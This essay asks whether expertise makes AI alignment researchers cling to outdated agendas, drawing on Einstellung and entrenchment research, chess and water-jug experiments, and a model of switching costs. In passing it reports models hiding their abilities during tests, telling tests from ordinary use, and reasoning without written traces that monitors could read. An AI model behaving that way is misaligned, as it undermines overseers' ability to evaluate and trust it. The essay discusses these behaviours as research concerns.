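# Does expertise keep alignment researchers in approaches that no longer fit?

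## What the question asks, and four reasons researchers stay with an approach

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and keep doing so as they become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a set of research priorities from Singapore's AI safety institute, defines it similarly and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

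People come to alignment research from machine learning, mathematics, philosophy, software engineering and other fields. Psychologists have long suspected that the knowledge that makes experts fast at familiar work can also keep them from seeing a better method. If that holds for alignment, someone with ten years of training in one discipline may take alignment to be the sort of problem that discipline solves, and keep thinking so after the evidence suggests otherwise. It is hard to establish whether this happens, partly because a researcher who never changes approach may have excellent reasons.

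### The main agendas

An alignment agenda is a research programme based on a particular view of what makes AI systems unsafe and how to fix it. There are dozens of these agendas. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety sorts about 800 links into agendas and gives each agenda a "theory of change", the steps by which the work is supposed to make AI safer. Four agendas, or families of agendas, are most relevant to this report.

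Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and reasoning are, meant to help align systems that may not exist yet. One of its results concerns two programs that can read each other's source code. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, guarantees that both cooperate, whereas the standard analysis of this game predicts that both defect. People usually need graduate-level mathematics to contribute. Dovetail, an agent foundations group, asked for it in a 2026 fellowship notice that listed measure theory and ergodic theory among its subjects. Dovetail also told applicants that none of the work involves machine learning as such, though the theorems should apply to machine-learning systems. The community is small. Iliad's *Announcing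 Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people.

Prosaic alignment is work on systems built with current machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Much of it involves training a language model further until its outputs match what the developers want. Arb Research calls this part "iterative alignment" and estimates that more than 500 people work on it full-time, most of them on AI company teams that refine models after the initial training. The usual background is a machine-learning degree or some years of software engineering.

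Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach called reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. They hope to use the results to spot dangerous reasoning inside a model or to predict what it will do in untested situations. The work requires practical machine learning skills, and some of its early ideas came from neuroscience.

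Evaluations are systematic tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it hides its abilities during a test. They need software engineers and people who can design experiments, plus specialists in biology or computer security when the test concerns those subjects. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts, McLean (2024) likens interpretability to neuroscience and evaluation from the outside to behavioural psychology.

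Researchers' training loosely matches the agendas they work on, and recruiters use that match. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, divides the making of an AI system into five stages: define the desired behaviour, measure it, train, test and deploy. Levine writes that machine-learning researchers often concentrate on training and testing, while defining and measuring depend on mathematicians, philosophers, economists and others. The paper then arranges the open problems by mathematical field so that readers can find their own. This is a sensible way to recruit mathematicians, but it means that a logician will work on cooperation between programs, and an algebraist on how networks represent concepts, without either having had to ask which problem matters more.

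### Einstellung and entrenchment

Psychologists use two terms for the ways in which knowledge might get in an expert's way, and people easily run them together.

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps a person from finding a better one. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) explains how experimenters detect it. They give people a problem that has both a familiar solution and a better one, then a nearly identical problem in which only the better one works. Anyone who misses the better solution in the first problem but finds it in the second was able to find it all along. Strong chess players often show this pattern, and they believe they are searching for alternatives while their eyes keep returning to the familiar solution.

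Cognitive entrenchment is a broader notion. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, defines it as a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas, the way their knowledge of a field is organised. Dane proposes that entrenchment varies with a person's surroundings and focus of attention as well as their expertise, so experts need not become inflexible.

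Einstellung is a block on a single problem, and non-experts experience it too. In the classic experiment, five practice puzzles were enough to produce it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) point out in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* that five puzzles hardly make anyone an expert. Entrenchment is a lasting property of what a person knows, so it would show up across many problems.

Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to know why a model gave a dishonest answer, and first thinks of training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. If that idea keeps the researcher from reading the model's own written reasoning, where the explanation is easy to see, this is Einstellung, and it should go away once SAEs are unavailable. An entrenched researcher would still treat the dishonest answer, and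 the next ten problems, as a matter of finding the right features, even without SAEs.

It is tempting to assume that entrenched people suffer more often from Einstellung. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the definitions.

### Four explanations for staying

A researcher who has worked on one agenda for ten years may carry on after the results have thinned out, and entrenchment is one possible explanation. Bilalić and colleagues describe two kinds of inflexibility. In one, a person's usual method still works, so they never notice a better one. A technique that keeps yielding publishable papers could have this effect on alignment researchers. In the other, the task changes and the person cannot suppress the old procedures, which might happen to a researcher whose methods date from much weaker models. If entrenchment is a cause, a researcher should become less willing to change over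 the years, and an equally able newcomer who sees the same evidence should rate the alternative more highly.

Selection produces the same outward pattern without changing anyone's thinking, through who enters a field, who stays and who gets funded. Dovetail chooses people who like proving theorems, so its members will like proving theorems whatever effect experience has on them. If people who lose faith in an agenda leave it, those who remain will look stubborn as a group even though each of them is open to persuasion. Published records are also selective. Arb Research concedes that its review mostly captures work on problems one can already write a paper about, so a researcher who has moved to a half-formed idea may not appear in it. The main sign of selection is that researchers already had the preference when they started.

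Researchers may also stay because switching is difficult. Dovetail estimates that newcomers need roughly six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts relate to the research problems, and that big results tend to take longer than its ten-week fellowship. Those figures are for people who have the right mathematics, are paid and meet regularly with a supervisor. A senior researcher who changes agenda may also give up collaborators, a reputation and perhaps a job. Funding also discourages moving from iterative alignment, which most of the AI industry funds, to agent foundations, which has no comparable backing. Staying with a weakening approach because one would lose more than one gained by switching is rational persistence, though it can still be bad for the field. A researcher who does this is not acting on their opinion of the approach, and might well advise a student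 to start somewhere else.

Finally, a researcher may be right to stay with an approach. Evan Hubinger, one of the experts McLean interviewed, defended the very theoretical research of earlier years because no highly capable general-purpose models then existed to experiment on. Hubinger also thought that the best work had since become empirical. If that is correct, researchers who stuck to theory in the early period were not being rigid, and the same judgement would have led them to move to empirical work later. A researcher with sound judgement should follow the evidence and be able to name in advance a result that would change their mind.

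Two imagined interventions help distinguish the explanations. One removes the familiar method, as the one-solution problem does. The other lets researchers switch without loss by guaranteeing their salary, standing and time to retrain.

| Why the researcher stays | If the familiar method were unavailable | If switching were free |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Finds a better method that was within reach all along, or rebuilds the old one under another name | Stays, because the alternative does not look worth a move |
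| Selection | Looks for other work that suits the same tastes, perhaps outside alignment | Mostly stays, because the work itself was the attraction |
| Switching costs and incentives | Takes up an alternative they already knew about | Moves |
| Sound judgement | Changes method reluctantly and gets worse results | Stays until the evidence changes |

Making it free to switch approaches would identify the researchers held back by switching costs, but little else. Entrenchment is harder to distinguish from sound judgement, because both kinds of researcher would decline to switch and give reasons for staying. Asking them doesn't help much because, as Bilalić and colleagues stress, people under the Einstellung effect are unaware of it. An entrenched researcher will therefore sincerely report having weighed the alternatives. Having researchers work without their usual method is more informative,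 provided that someone can tell whether their results get better or worse.

More than one of these explanations can also apply to the same person. A mathematician may enter agent foundations out of taste, become entrenched over ten years, and then find that leaving would mean giving up a lot. A correlation between researchers' degrees and their agendas is therefore compatible with all four explanations.

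### The missing known answer

In the chess experiments, the experimenters know the better move, so they can identify the players who missed it and use the one-solution version to check whether those players could have found it. But nobody knows which alignment agenda is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether current safeguards will work well enough on more capable systems.

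Researchers disagree about what success would be. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three conceptions in the machine-learning literature: that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that it does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and that it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. These can conflict. For example, reducing a model's tendency to make things up makes it more reliable, but a researcher who worries about AI takeover may object unless specific countermeasures come with it, because it also makes the system more competent. So a method can fit well under one conception and badly under another, and a researcher who looks rigid to a colleague may be working on a different problem.

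Progress is almost as hard to judge within a single agenda. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic interpretability has no accepted metrics for whether an explanation of a network is faithful, complete or useful. Sharkey and colleagues, several of whom work in the field's leading groups, say the field has a long way to go before it makes satisfactory progress towards most of its goals. This could equally be true of a young method that needs more time or one that will never deliver.

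The remaining signs that an approach no longer fits are weaker, and the most familiar is a failed prediction. Jamie Bernardi, another of McLean's interviewees, argued that advanced AI was once expected to be an agent that reasons its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas today's systems draw their power from enormous amounts of training data. That should count against work that depends on the older picture. A defender can reply that the picture was always about later systems than these. This is somewhat plausible, but it is an easy reply to make, and experts in other fields have made similar ones. Bilalić and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's finding that expert political scientists kept their theories and discounted the evidence when events proved their predictions wrong.

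A loss to a simple baseline is more concrete. Researchers compare an elaborate method with the simplest method that might do the same job, usually on a proxy task, which is measurable and stands in for the real goal. If the simple method wins, the elaborate one is not the best tool for that task. Whether it is a bad tool for making AI safe depends on how good the proxy was. This is one reason Jha and colleagues want researchers to keep the ideal of alignment separate from the proxies they use in experiments. A researcher's complaint about the proxy is more credible if they made it before the comparison.

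A change in the systems under study may be the most useful sign that an approach no longer fits, because researchers can observe it without first deciding which agenda is right. Singapore AISI reports that some models have recently begun to show evaluation awareness, meaning that they can tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluators can therefore no longer safely assume that a model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. Researchers who monitor models by reading their written reasoning face a similar threat because, as Levine notes, newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything. Such changes remove old reasons for confidence in a method but don't show which method should replace it.

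These signs help only researchers who see them. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, a theoretical work on when people discover that their model of the world is wrong, assumes that they neglect information that would be irrelevant if the model were right. They still discover some errors, because even the data they attend to begins to look wrong, but other errors can last indefinitely. For example, an evaluator will notice if their own benchmark starts to give nonsensical scores. But an interpretability researcher who considers comparisons with simple baselines irrelevant will not run them, and so will never learn that the baseline would have performed better.

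## Theories of why expertise could make people rigid or flexible

Practice makes familiar tasks quicker. Psychologists have proposed several causes for that speed, and most explanations of why experts might miss a better method start from one of them. In most of these theories, an expert's usual answer comes to mind first, but they are much less clear about whether the expert then considers alternatives.

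### How practice could produce rigidity

The oldest theory is automatisation. A learner at first attends to every step but, after enough consistent practice, performs the whole sequence quickly, with little effort or voluntary control. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet trace this idea back to 1899 and explain how it could hinder experts. A task's general appearance triggers the practised response, which is then hard to stop even when that particular task needs a different one.

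*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1981) gives a more detailed account, based on ACT, a computer model of the mind and the forerunner of ACT-R. In ACT, skills consist of if-then rules. A beginner has only facts about the task and must keep them in mind while working out what to do, either by general problem-solving or by analogy with a worked example. Practice merges rules that regularly follow one another into a single rule. It also builds the necessary facts into the rules, so the person no longer has to recall them. Anderson calls this "knowledge compilation" and cites the Einstellung effect as part of the evidence for it. After that, a rule grows stronger each time the person applies it successfully, and its strength helps determine which of several matching rules they use.

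The interpretability researcher who wants to know why a model gave a dishonest answer might, as a beginner, list some ways of finding out, compare them, settle on an SAE and choose which part of the network to train it on. After fifty projects, those steps may have shrunk to one rule, which is to train an SAE whenever a model behaves oddly. The researcher then skips comparing alternatives, along with the other intermediate steps, and is unlikely to miss it because the rule works without it.

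ACT doesn't always favour the strongest rule, though, because a more specific rule takes precedence over a general one. This is how English speakers say "men" despite a well-practised rule for adding an s. An expert who has learned the exceptions should therefore switch easily. A preference for the usual method may also be reasonable. In ACT-R, as Anderson (1996) summarises it, the processes that select knowledge are tuned to the statistics of the environment. A method that has solved most of a researcher's past problems is a good first guess for the next one, if the next one is similar.

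*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) explains the speed-up from practice without any change in rules. Each time people attend to a problem, they store a separate memory of it, and attending to the same problem later brings those memories back whether they want them or not. At the same time, they may be working out the answer by a general method, which Logan calls the algorithm, and they respond with whichever answer comes first. For example, children begin to add by counting and later simply remember the sums.

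Memory tends to win this race because, on the nth encounter with a problem, n − 1 stored instances compete with one algorithm. If they all had the same distribution of finishing times, the algorithm would win one race in n. Logan simulated less even races, in which the algorithm took 350 to 450 milliseconds on average and a stored instance took 400 or 500. Averaged over all conditions, the algorithm won 21% of races after 16 presentations and 16% after 32.

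The algorithm remains available, however, so adults can still add by counting if they have to. Logan's theory therefore fits the Einstellung effect well, because when the remembered answer is removed, as in a one-solution problem, the slower reasoning can finish. The theory explains entrenchment poorly. Logan expects little transfer to new problems, since they match no stored instance, so the theory predicts rigidity only when a researcher mistakes a new problem for an old one. The details of the race between memory and the algorithm are also in doubt. Rickard had people practise invented arithmetic and found that they relied entirely on memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. Learning was highly specific to the practised problems, as Logan would expect, but the response times did not fit his theory.

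Anderson's and Logan's accounts both suggest that more practice should strengthen the block. Crooks and McNeil report this effect for the classic puzzles in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. But Logan's races last under a second, whereas a research project lasts months, which gives even very slow reasoning time to finish. Explaining rigidity in research therefore also requires a reason why people stop thinking early. One reason, as Bilalić and colleagues note, is that the familiar solution works. A researcher might stop looking for alternatives once they have written the first method that came to mind into a grant proposal.

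### Why experts might be more flexible

Chunk theory and its successor, template theory, imply instead that expertise should make people more flexible. Both assume that experts store chunks, familiar patterns linked to possible actions. With experience these chunks become more finely differentiated, so an expert can respond differently to two situations that look the same to a novice. Some chunks develop into templates, which have slots that the expert can quickly fill with the details of the case at hand. Experts therefore have more alternatives, notice smaller differences and can revise their description of a situation faster. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the more expertise people have, the harder it should be to fixate them on a stereotyped response.

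The same theories can explain why the familiar solution comes to mind first. It has turned up in more contexts, so more chunks lead to it, while a rarer solution takes longer to recall. An expert finds the rarer one if it comes to mind before they stop looking, which is more likely if they have met it often. Bilalić and colleagues point out that Anderson's rule strengths or Logan's stored instances can explain this equally well. All these theories are compatible with both rigid and flexible experts, so we can't conclude much from them without experiments.

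These theories suggest that experts should be flexible only among the approaches they know. A strong chess player knows the rarer winning patterns because they are part of chess. An interpretability researcher, however, may know a dozen ways to train an SAE and almost nothing about designing evaluations. This researcher could switch easily between types of SAE but never consider a method that doesn't use one.

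Chess players also find out quickly when they have made a mistake. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that people can gain expertise from experience only if it gives them immediate and accurate feedback, which requires a predictable task. Alignment researchers get such feedback on whether their code runs or their proof holds, but not on whether their work will make a future system safer. Ten years in the field could therefore make someone very good at using a method without making them any better at judging how useful it is.

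### Dane's argument about entrenchment

Dane's argument covers everything an expert knows about a domain, so it is more relevant to someone who stays with an agenda for ten years. According to the summary in Trinh (2019), *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, people's schemas become larger, more detailed, more accurate and more interrelated as they learn. The schemas also become more stable, and Phan and Ngu (2021), in *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment*, quote Dane as saying that this may come at least partly from how often experts use them. Experts then settle on one best way of solving problems in their domain and have trouble moving beyond it. Dane links this to the loss of flexibility that earlier research had reported in solving problems, adapting and coming up with creative ideas.

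Interrelated knowledge might be hard to change. For example, a researcher may have chosen their tools, standards of evidence and list of dangers to suit one picture of advanced AI. Giving up that picture would mean revising all of these, whereas someone who joined the field last year has little to revise.

Dane expects experts to be less entrenched if they work in a changeable environment or attend to matters outside their domain. A changeable environment presumably keeps producing cases that experts' schemas don't fit, so they have to keep adjusting those schemas. Attending to other domains would interrupt the constant use that makes schemas stable, and might supply other ways of looking at a problem. Two equally expert people could therefore differ a good deal in how entrenched they are.

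Alignment researchers can often keep using an old method even though AI companies release new models every few months, so their environment may be less changeable than it looks. For example, an interpretability researcher can train the same sort of SAE on each new model and get a new set of features every time. But an evaluator whose tests stop working because models recognise them has to rethink what a test result means. If Dane is right, entrenchment should be worst among researchers whose methods keep producing results, whether or not those results still matter.

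Trinh noted in 2019 that no study had yet tested either of Dane's two conditions or measured entrenchment in organisations. Trinh also objects that explanations of this kind would make experts at the same level in the same field equally rigid, which they plainly are not. This is a good objection to a simple theory of automatisation, but it seems weaker against Dane's theory, because colleagues with equal expertise can work in different surroundings and attend to different things. Trinh proposes a motivational explanation instead, in which experts avoid methods that might make them look incompetent because they are under pressure to keep up their performance and reputation. Data from a small sample of healthcare professionals partly supported this explanation. A researcher in this position might see that the new method is better, so the obstacle would be closer to what the researcher stands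 to lose by switching than to entrenchment.

Phan and Ngu defend entrenchment, arguing that sticking to what one knows saves time and mental effort. The argument has some merit, but they apply the term very broadly. One of their examples is a student who insists on majoring in history although her family worries about her job prospects. She may be choosing history because she likes it. If entrenchment includes cases like hers, we can't distinguish it from selection or sound judgement.

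### Routine and adaptive experts

Hatano and Inagaki (1984), in *Two Courses of Expertise*, offer another reason why equally practised people might differ. A routine expert performs a procedure quickly and accurately, but only while conditions stay the same. Their example is an amateur gardener who grows Saint Paulia flowers by following instructions in a greenhouse that controls its own temperature and humidity. An adaptive expert also understands why the procedure works, and can therefore modify it or invent a new one when conditions change. An experienced farmer who can cope with unusual weather or a plant disease is an adaptive expert.

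Routine expertise can be impressive. Hatano and Inagaki describe abacus masters who calculate on an imagined abacus and can repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but whose memory for letters and the names of fruit is ordinary.

Hatano and Inagaki tentatively suggest three influences on which sort of expert a person becomes. The first is whether the materials vary in ways nobody controls, since variation forces people to modify the procedure and lets them see what happens. The second is the stakes, since people experiment playfully when little depends on the result and keep to a safe version of the procedure when they are working for a reward. The third is whether the people around them value understanding or prompt results.

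It is hard to find a part of alignment research where all three conditions favour adaptive expertise. Agent foundations has a culture that values understanding, but theorems don't vary unpredictably as crops do. Teams that refine commercial models see plenty of unexpected behaviour, but they usually work under release deadlines. Junior researchers in any agenda need publications, and the safest way to get one is to apply an accepted method in a conventional way.

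Even adaptive expertise may not lead people to abandon an approach that no longer fits, since they can adapt within it, as a farmer does in a drought by changing how they farm. Similarly, a researcher who thoroughly understands why SAEs work might find an ingenious fix for each failure, and so take longer than a routine user to conclude that the method should be abandoned.

### When staying put is rational

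An expert can also be rational in refusing to switch. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models an agent who becomes more productive with a technology by using it. Productivity with any one technology is limited, so long-run growth requires moving to better ones, but each move destroys some expertise, and a bigger leap destroys more. An agent may become so skilled at one technology that switching is never worthwhile. A less skilled agent loses less expertise by switching, so they keep switching and can eventually overtake the expert.

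The agents in that model consider only present output. In *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, Karp and Lee (2000) let agents consider the future too, and show that they then switch under a wider range of conditions, even when switching reduces output at first. If the agents are patient enough, overtaking no longer occurs. Experts may also switch while less skilled agents stay, because agents whose lack of skill would largely carry over to the new technology may do best to master the old one first.

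A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates how this could apply to a researcher. Let T be the number of years left in which the researcher's work can matter. Let fA and fB be the promise of the old and new approaches, meaning the useful progress per year that someone fully skilled in each would make. Retraining takes L years, after which the researcher is s times as skilled in the new approach as in the old one.

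Staying yields T × fA.

Switching yields (T − L) × fB × s.

Staying is therefore better when fA / fB is greater than s × (T − L) / T. The table gives this threshold for L = 1.5 and s = 0.7.

| Years left (T) | Stay while the old approach is at least this many times as promising as the new one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.60 |

A researcher with five years left should stay with the old approach until it is only about half as promising as the new one. With two years left, they should stay until it is less than a fifth as promising, because retraining would take three-quarters of their remaining time. A newcomer would have to learn either approach from scratch, so they should choose the more promising one.

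For alignment researchers, T depends on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when extremely capable AI will arrive. A 25-year-old researcher who expects it in two years, and thinks research after that will come too late, has as short a horizon as a colleague about to retire. This researcher might stick with their own approach even though they consider an alternative four times as promising. A colleague who expects to have ten years would probably call that entrenchment, but the decision is correct given the two-year forecast.

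The result for short timelines depends heavily on how long retraining takes. If retraining time L were half a year instead of a year and a half, the threshold at T = 2 would rise from 0.18 to just over a half. The argument that it's too late to switch therefore needs a realistic estimate of how long switching would take.

The model treats T as known, but in practice it is uncertain. Suppose a researcher thinks T is equally likely to be one year or nine. The average is still five, but the threshold rises slightly, from 0.49 to about 0.53, because someone who switches will at worst achieve nothing, and if they have nine years, they have plenty of time to use their new skills.

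More seriously, the model omits the value of information, because it allows only one final choice. Suppose T is 5, fA is 0.6, and fB is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Staying yields 3.0, and switching immediately yields 2.45 on average. But if six months of trying the new approach would reveal the value of fB, and would count towards retraining if the researcher then switched, trying it before deciding yields 3.8 on average, more than either. For a researcher with several years left, the model thus justifies staying with an old approach much better than it justifies never having tried the new one.

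The model also assumes that the researcher's estimate of fA is accurate, but expertise may inflate it. An entrenched researcher might calculate correctly from a wrong estimate. If someone with five years left thinks their approach is 50% more promising than it is, they will stay until its true promise is about 0.33 times that of the alternative. A researcher with an accurate estimate and 2.8 years left would do the same.

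## Experiments on experts who meet a familiar solution or a changed task

Psychologists have tested whether people miss a better method while their usual one still works, and whether old knowledge hinders experts when the task changes.

### Luchins's water jugs

Abraham Luchins, an American psychologist, published the classic experiment in 1942. Participants had three unmarked jugs of known size and had to work out how to measure a given amount of water. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe a problem with jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice:

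127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Participants solved several problems in this way. They then had to measure 20 units with jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The practised method still works:

49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20

But it is simpler to fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3:

23 − 3 = 20

Because both methods work, this is a two-solution problem. Luchins followed it with a one-solution problem, which looked similar but required the short method.

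According to Bilalić and colleagues, more than 80% of participants missed the short method in the two-solution problems, and 64% then failed the one-solution problem. In a control group that skipped the practice problems, only 5% failed it.

No single percentage describes the effect, because figures vary between versions of the experiment and Luchins tested thousands of people of all ages. Shulman (1951) reports in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* that college freshmen used the long method for 77% of their answers to the first two problems that had two solutions.

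Crooks and McNeil repeated the experiment with 81 undergraduates and varied the number of practice problems:

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two-solution problems | Solved the one-solution problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice problem was enough to make most students miss the shortcut. Luchins's more striking result did not replicate as well. After five practice problems, every student solved the one-solution problem, whereas 64% of Luchins's participants had failed it. Judging by the percentages, this group had only 11 students, but if the true failure rate were 64%, the chance that all 11 would succeed would be about one in 76,000. It took 40 practice problems before most students failed. It therefore seems easy to make people overlook a shortcut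 when another method works, but much harder when the shortcut is the only solution.

Some theories predict that people regain their flexibility once a method becomes fully automatic, because this frees attention for other things. Crooks and McNeil found no sign of this, although 40 puzzles may be too few to test it. People with the same amount of practice may also learn different things from it. In *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set*, Sovansky Winter and Ohlsson identified several strategies that people use on the jug problems and found that getting stuck was related to how specific a person's strategy was.

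Shulman doubted that the participants were making much of a mistake. Someone who has practised the long method can apply it in a few seconds, and stopping to look for a shorter one would probably take longer. This is a fair criticism of the two-solution problems, but it doesn't explain why anyone would fail the one-solution problem, where the long method is useless. Shulman also found a similar habit in rats, even though the long way took them real effort. Ten rats learned a short path to food, and Shulman then used a harness to make them run a long zigzag path about fifty times. With the harness off, they took the long path significantly more often than they had before.

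Pressure makes people more rigid. Shulman describes several experiments from 1950 in which psychologists frustrated participants or threatened their self-esteem, for example by telling them that a test had revealed neurotic tendencies. These participants had more trouble giving up the long method. In another experiment, people with less time to think before writing down an answer gave more rigid answers. An alignment team might likewise be more rigid a week before a model's release than when it is under less pressure.

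### The smothered mate

Psychologists can use chess to study the effect in real experts. A player's Elo rating measures strength based on results against other players. The average rating is 1500 and the standard deviation is 200, so a player rated 2100 is three standard deviations above average.

Pertti Saariluoma adapted the jug design to chess in 1990. As Bilalić and colleagues describe it, twelve players practised on four positions that they could win by smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which White gives up the queen to force a black piece onto the square that Black's king needs to escape. They then saw a position that allowed a smothered mate and two shorter wins. Ten of them missed both shorter wins. After practising one of the shorter wins, players found it when they saw the position again, but still missed the other.

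In another of Saariluoma's experiments, six players chose the best solution 11% of the time and a more familiar one 67% of the time. When six comparable players saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, they found the best solution 69% of the time.

Bilalić and colleagues considered these results suggestive but incomplete. Saariluoma had asked players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which gave them no time to look further, and most of them were not especially strong. The players who missed the shorter wins were also never given a version in which the shorter win was the only solution, so some of them may not have known the pattern.

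In their main experiment, Bilalić and colleagues gave 34 strong chess players unlimited time and asked them to find the shortest way to win while thinking aloud. The position allowed a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw a second version, in which a black bishop stood on a different square and prevented the smothered mate. The researchers showed only this second version to another 24, weaker players, to see how hard the shorter mate was to find. Twelve other experts looked at both solutions and guessed how many players at each level would find the shorter one.

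| Players (number) | Standard deviations above average | Found the shorter mate with the familiar one present | Other experts' prediction | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 5.5 | 100% | – | – |
| International masters (6) | 5 | 50% | 86% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 4 | 18% | 74% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 3 | 0% | 59% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 2 | – | – | 63% |
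| Class B (8) | 1 | – | – | 13% |
| Class C (8) | 0 | – | – | 0% |

Twenty-three players missed the shorter mate, and all of them found it after the bishop had moved, so it had been within their reach.

Bilalić and colleagues measure the size of the effect by comparing strong players who had the familiar solution in front of them with weaker players who did not. International masters did about as well as class A players, masters about as well as class B, and candidate masters the same as class C. Each gap in skill is about three standard deviations, large enough that the weaker player would almost never win a game against the stronger one.

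The numbers behind this estimate are small. The first comparison is between three successes out of six and five out of eight, and the second is between two out of eleven and one out of eight. In the third, nobody in either group succeeded, so candidate masters would also have matched complete beginners. "About three standard deviations" is therefore a rough figure for this one position. The six grandmasters' perfect score also calls for caution, because a statistical model that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to the results gives an average grandmaster only a 64% chance of finding the shorter mate.

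Another difficulty is that the players who failed may have stopped searching too early, whether or not the smothered mate was getting in the way. Everyone noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter mate. Grandmasters typically found it after seven seconds, while the players who failed gave up after eight or nine. Bilalić and colleagues conclude from these similar times that the weaker players were not less motivated. But in the one-solution version, masters took 44 seconds on average to find the shorter mate, and candidate masters took two minutes.

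Some of that slowness came from having seen the familiar solution. Bilalić and colleagues report that players who went straight to the one-solution problem solved it in 37 seconds, while players of similar strength who had tried the two-solution problem first took 78. The familiar mate kept distracting players after it had become impossible. But 37 seconds is still far longer than eight seconds, so the familiar solution may have hindered players in two ways, by holding their attention and by giving them a good enough reason to stop.

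### What other experts expected

The twelve experts who made predictions had an average rating of 2231, which put them between the candidate masters and the masters. They expected well over half the candidate masters to find the shorter mate, but none did. One of the twelve told the experimenters that no master would miss it.

Bilalić and colleagues take this as evidence that experts underestimate the Einstellung effect. That is plausible, but the twelve experts had just seen the answer, which makes most puzzles look easier. The experimenters could have separated the two explanations by also asking for predictions about the one-solution version. If the experts had been equally overconfident about that version, they would have been misjudging the puzzle's difficulty in general, and the familiar solution would have had little to do with their error.

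In either case, experts who already knew the better answer were poor judges of how many colleagues would miss it. An alignment researcher who has recently adopted a new method may similarly think nobody competent could overlook it, and may blame a colleague's failure to use it on stubbornness.

### Other positions and a rejected plan

A smothered mate is unusually memorable, and players don't normally look for the shortest of several winning lines. Bilalić and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 36 new experts and more ordinary positions. They gave the more natural instruction to find the best move within five minutes. On the four harder positions, international masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Every expert who missed a best move found it in the one-solution version.

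The comparison with weaker players again suggests that the familiar move lowered the experts' performance by around three standard deviations. Without that move, class A players succeeded 91% of the time, class B players 66% and class C players 47%. These percentages cover several positions and none is zero, so they support the estimate much better than the smothered mate result does. The experts' predictions were closer this time, at 97%, 89% and 73%, but still too high at every level, especially for the weakest experts.

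Stronger players did better partly because they often saw the best move straight away, and so had no Einstellung effect to overcome. International masters and grandmasters did this on half their attempts, masters on a quarter and candidate masters on 9%. But stronger players were also better at finding the best move after missing it at first. On the three positions where some players saw it at once, the top group later found it in 11 of the remaining 12 cases, masters in 13 of 24 and candidate masters in 11 of 32.

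In a fifth, easier position, all the experts found the best move despite the familiar one, but fewer than half the class C players did. The effect thus seems to appear when the better solution is hard for that player, so experts may avoid it on problems where beginners don't.

In both experiments, players failed because they were drawn to a familiar solution. A third experiment reversed this and may be closer to what happens in research. Bilalić and colleagues showed three related positions to twelve specialists in one line of play. In the first, a standard plan was correct. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, as these players knew. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had moved and the plan worked again.

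All twelve players solved the first two positions. In the third, four of the five grandmasters found the right plan, but none of the seven masters and candidate masters did. Most players mentioned the plan but rejected it. The four who succeeded were also dissatisfied with the alternatives, and went back to examine the plan more carefully.

Someone who has correctly rejected an approach can make the same mistake. Suppose a researcher tried using language models to check other models' work several years ago and correctly concluded that they weren't good enough. A researcher who still dismisses the idea because models make mistakes, without checking whether they now make few enough to be useful, may be rejecting a workable approach for an outdated reason. Experienced researchers have more opportunities to make this error, because newcomers haven't yet rejected any approaches.

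Stronger players were less rigid in all three experiments, and Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise is the way to avoid inflexibility. The evidence for this advice is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Nobody followed the same players as they improved, so players who are naturally prone to fixation may rarely become grandmasters. If this selection effect explains the pattern, further training would not make a rigid candidate master flexible. The strongest players may also know the rarer winning patterns better. Bilalić and colleagues chose specialists for the third experiment to reduce these differences, but they acknowledge that the grandmasters still evaluated the position better.

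### Where the players looked

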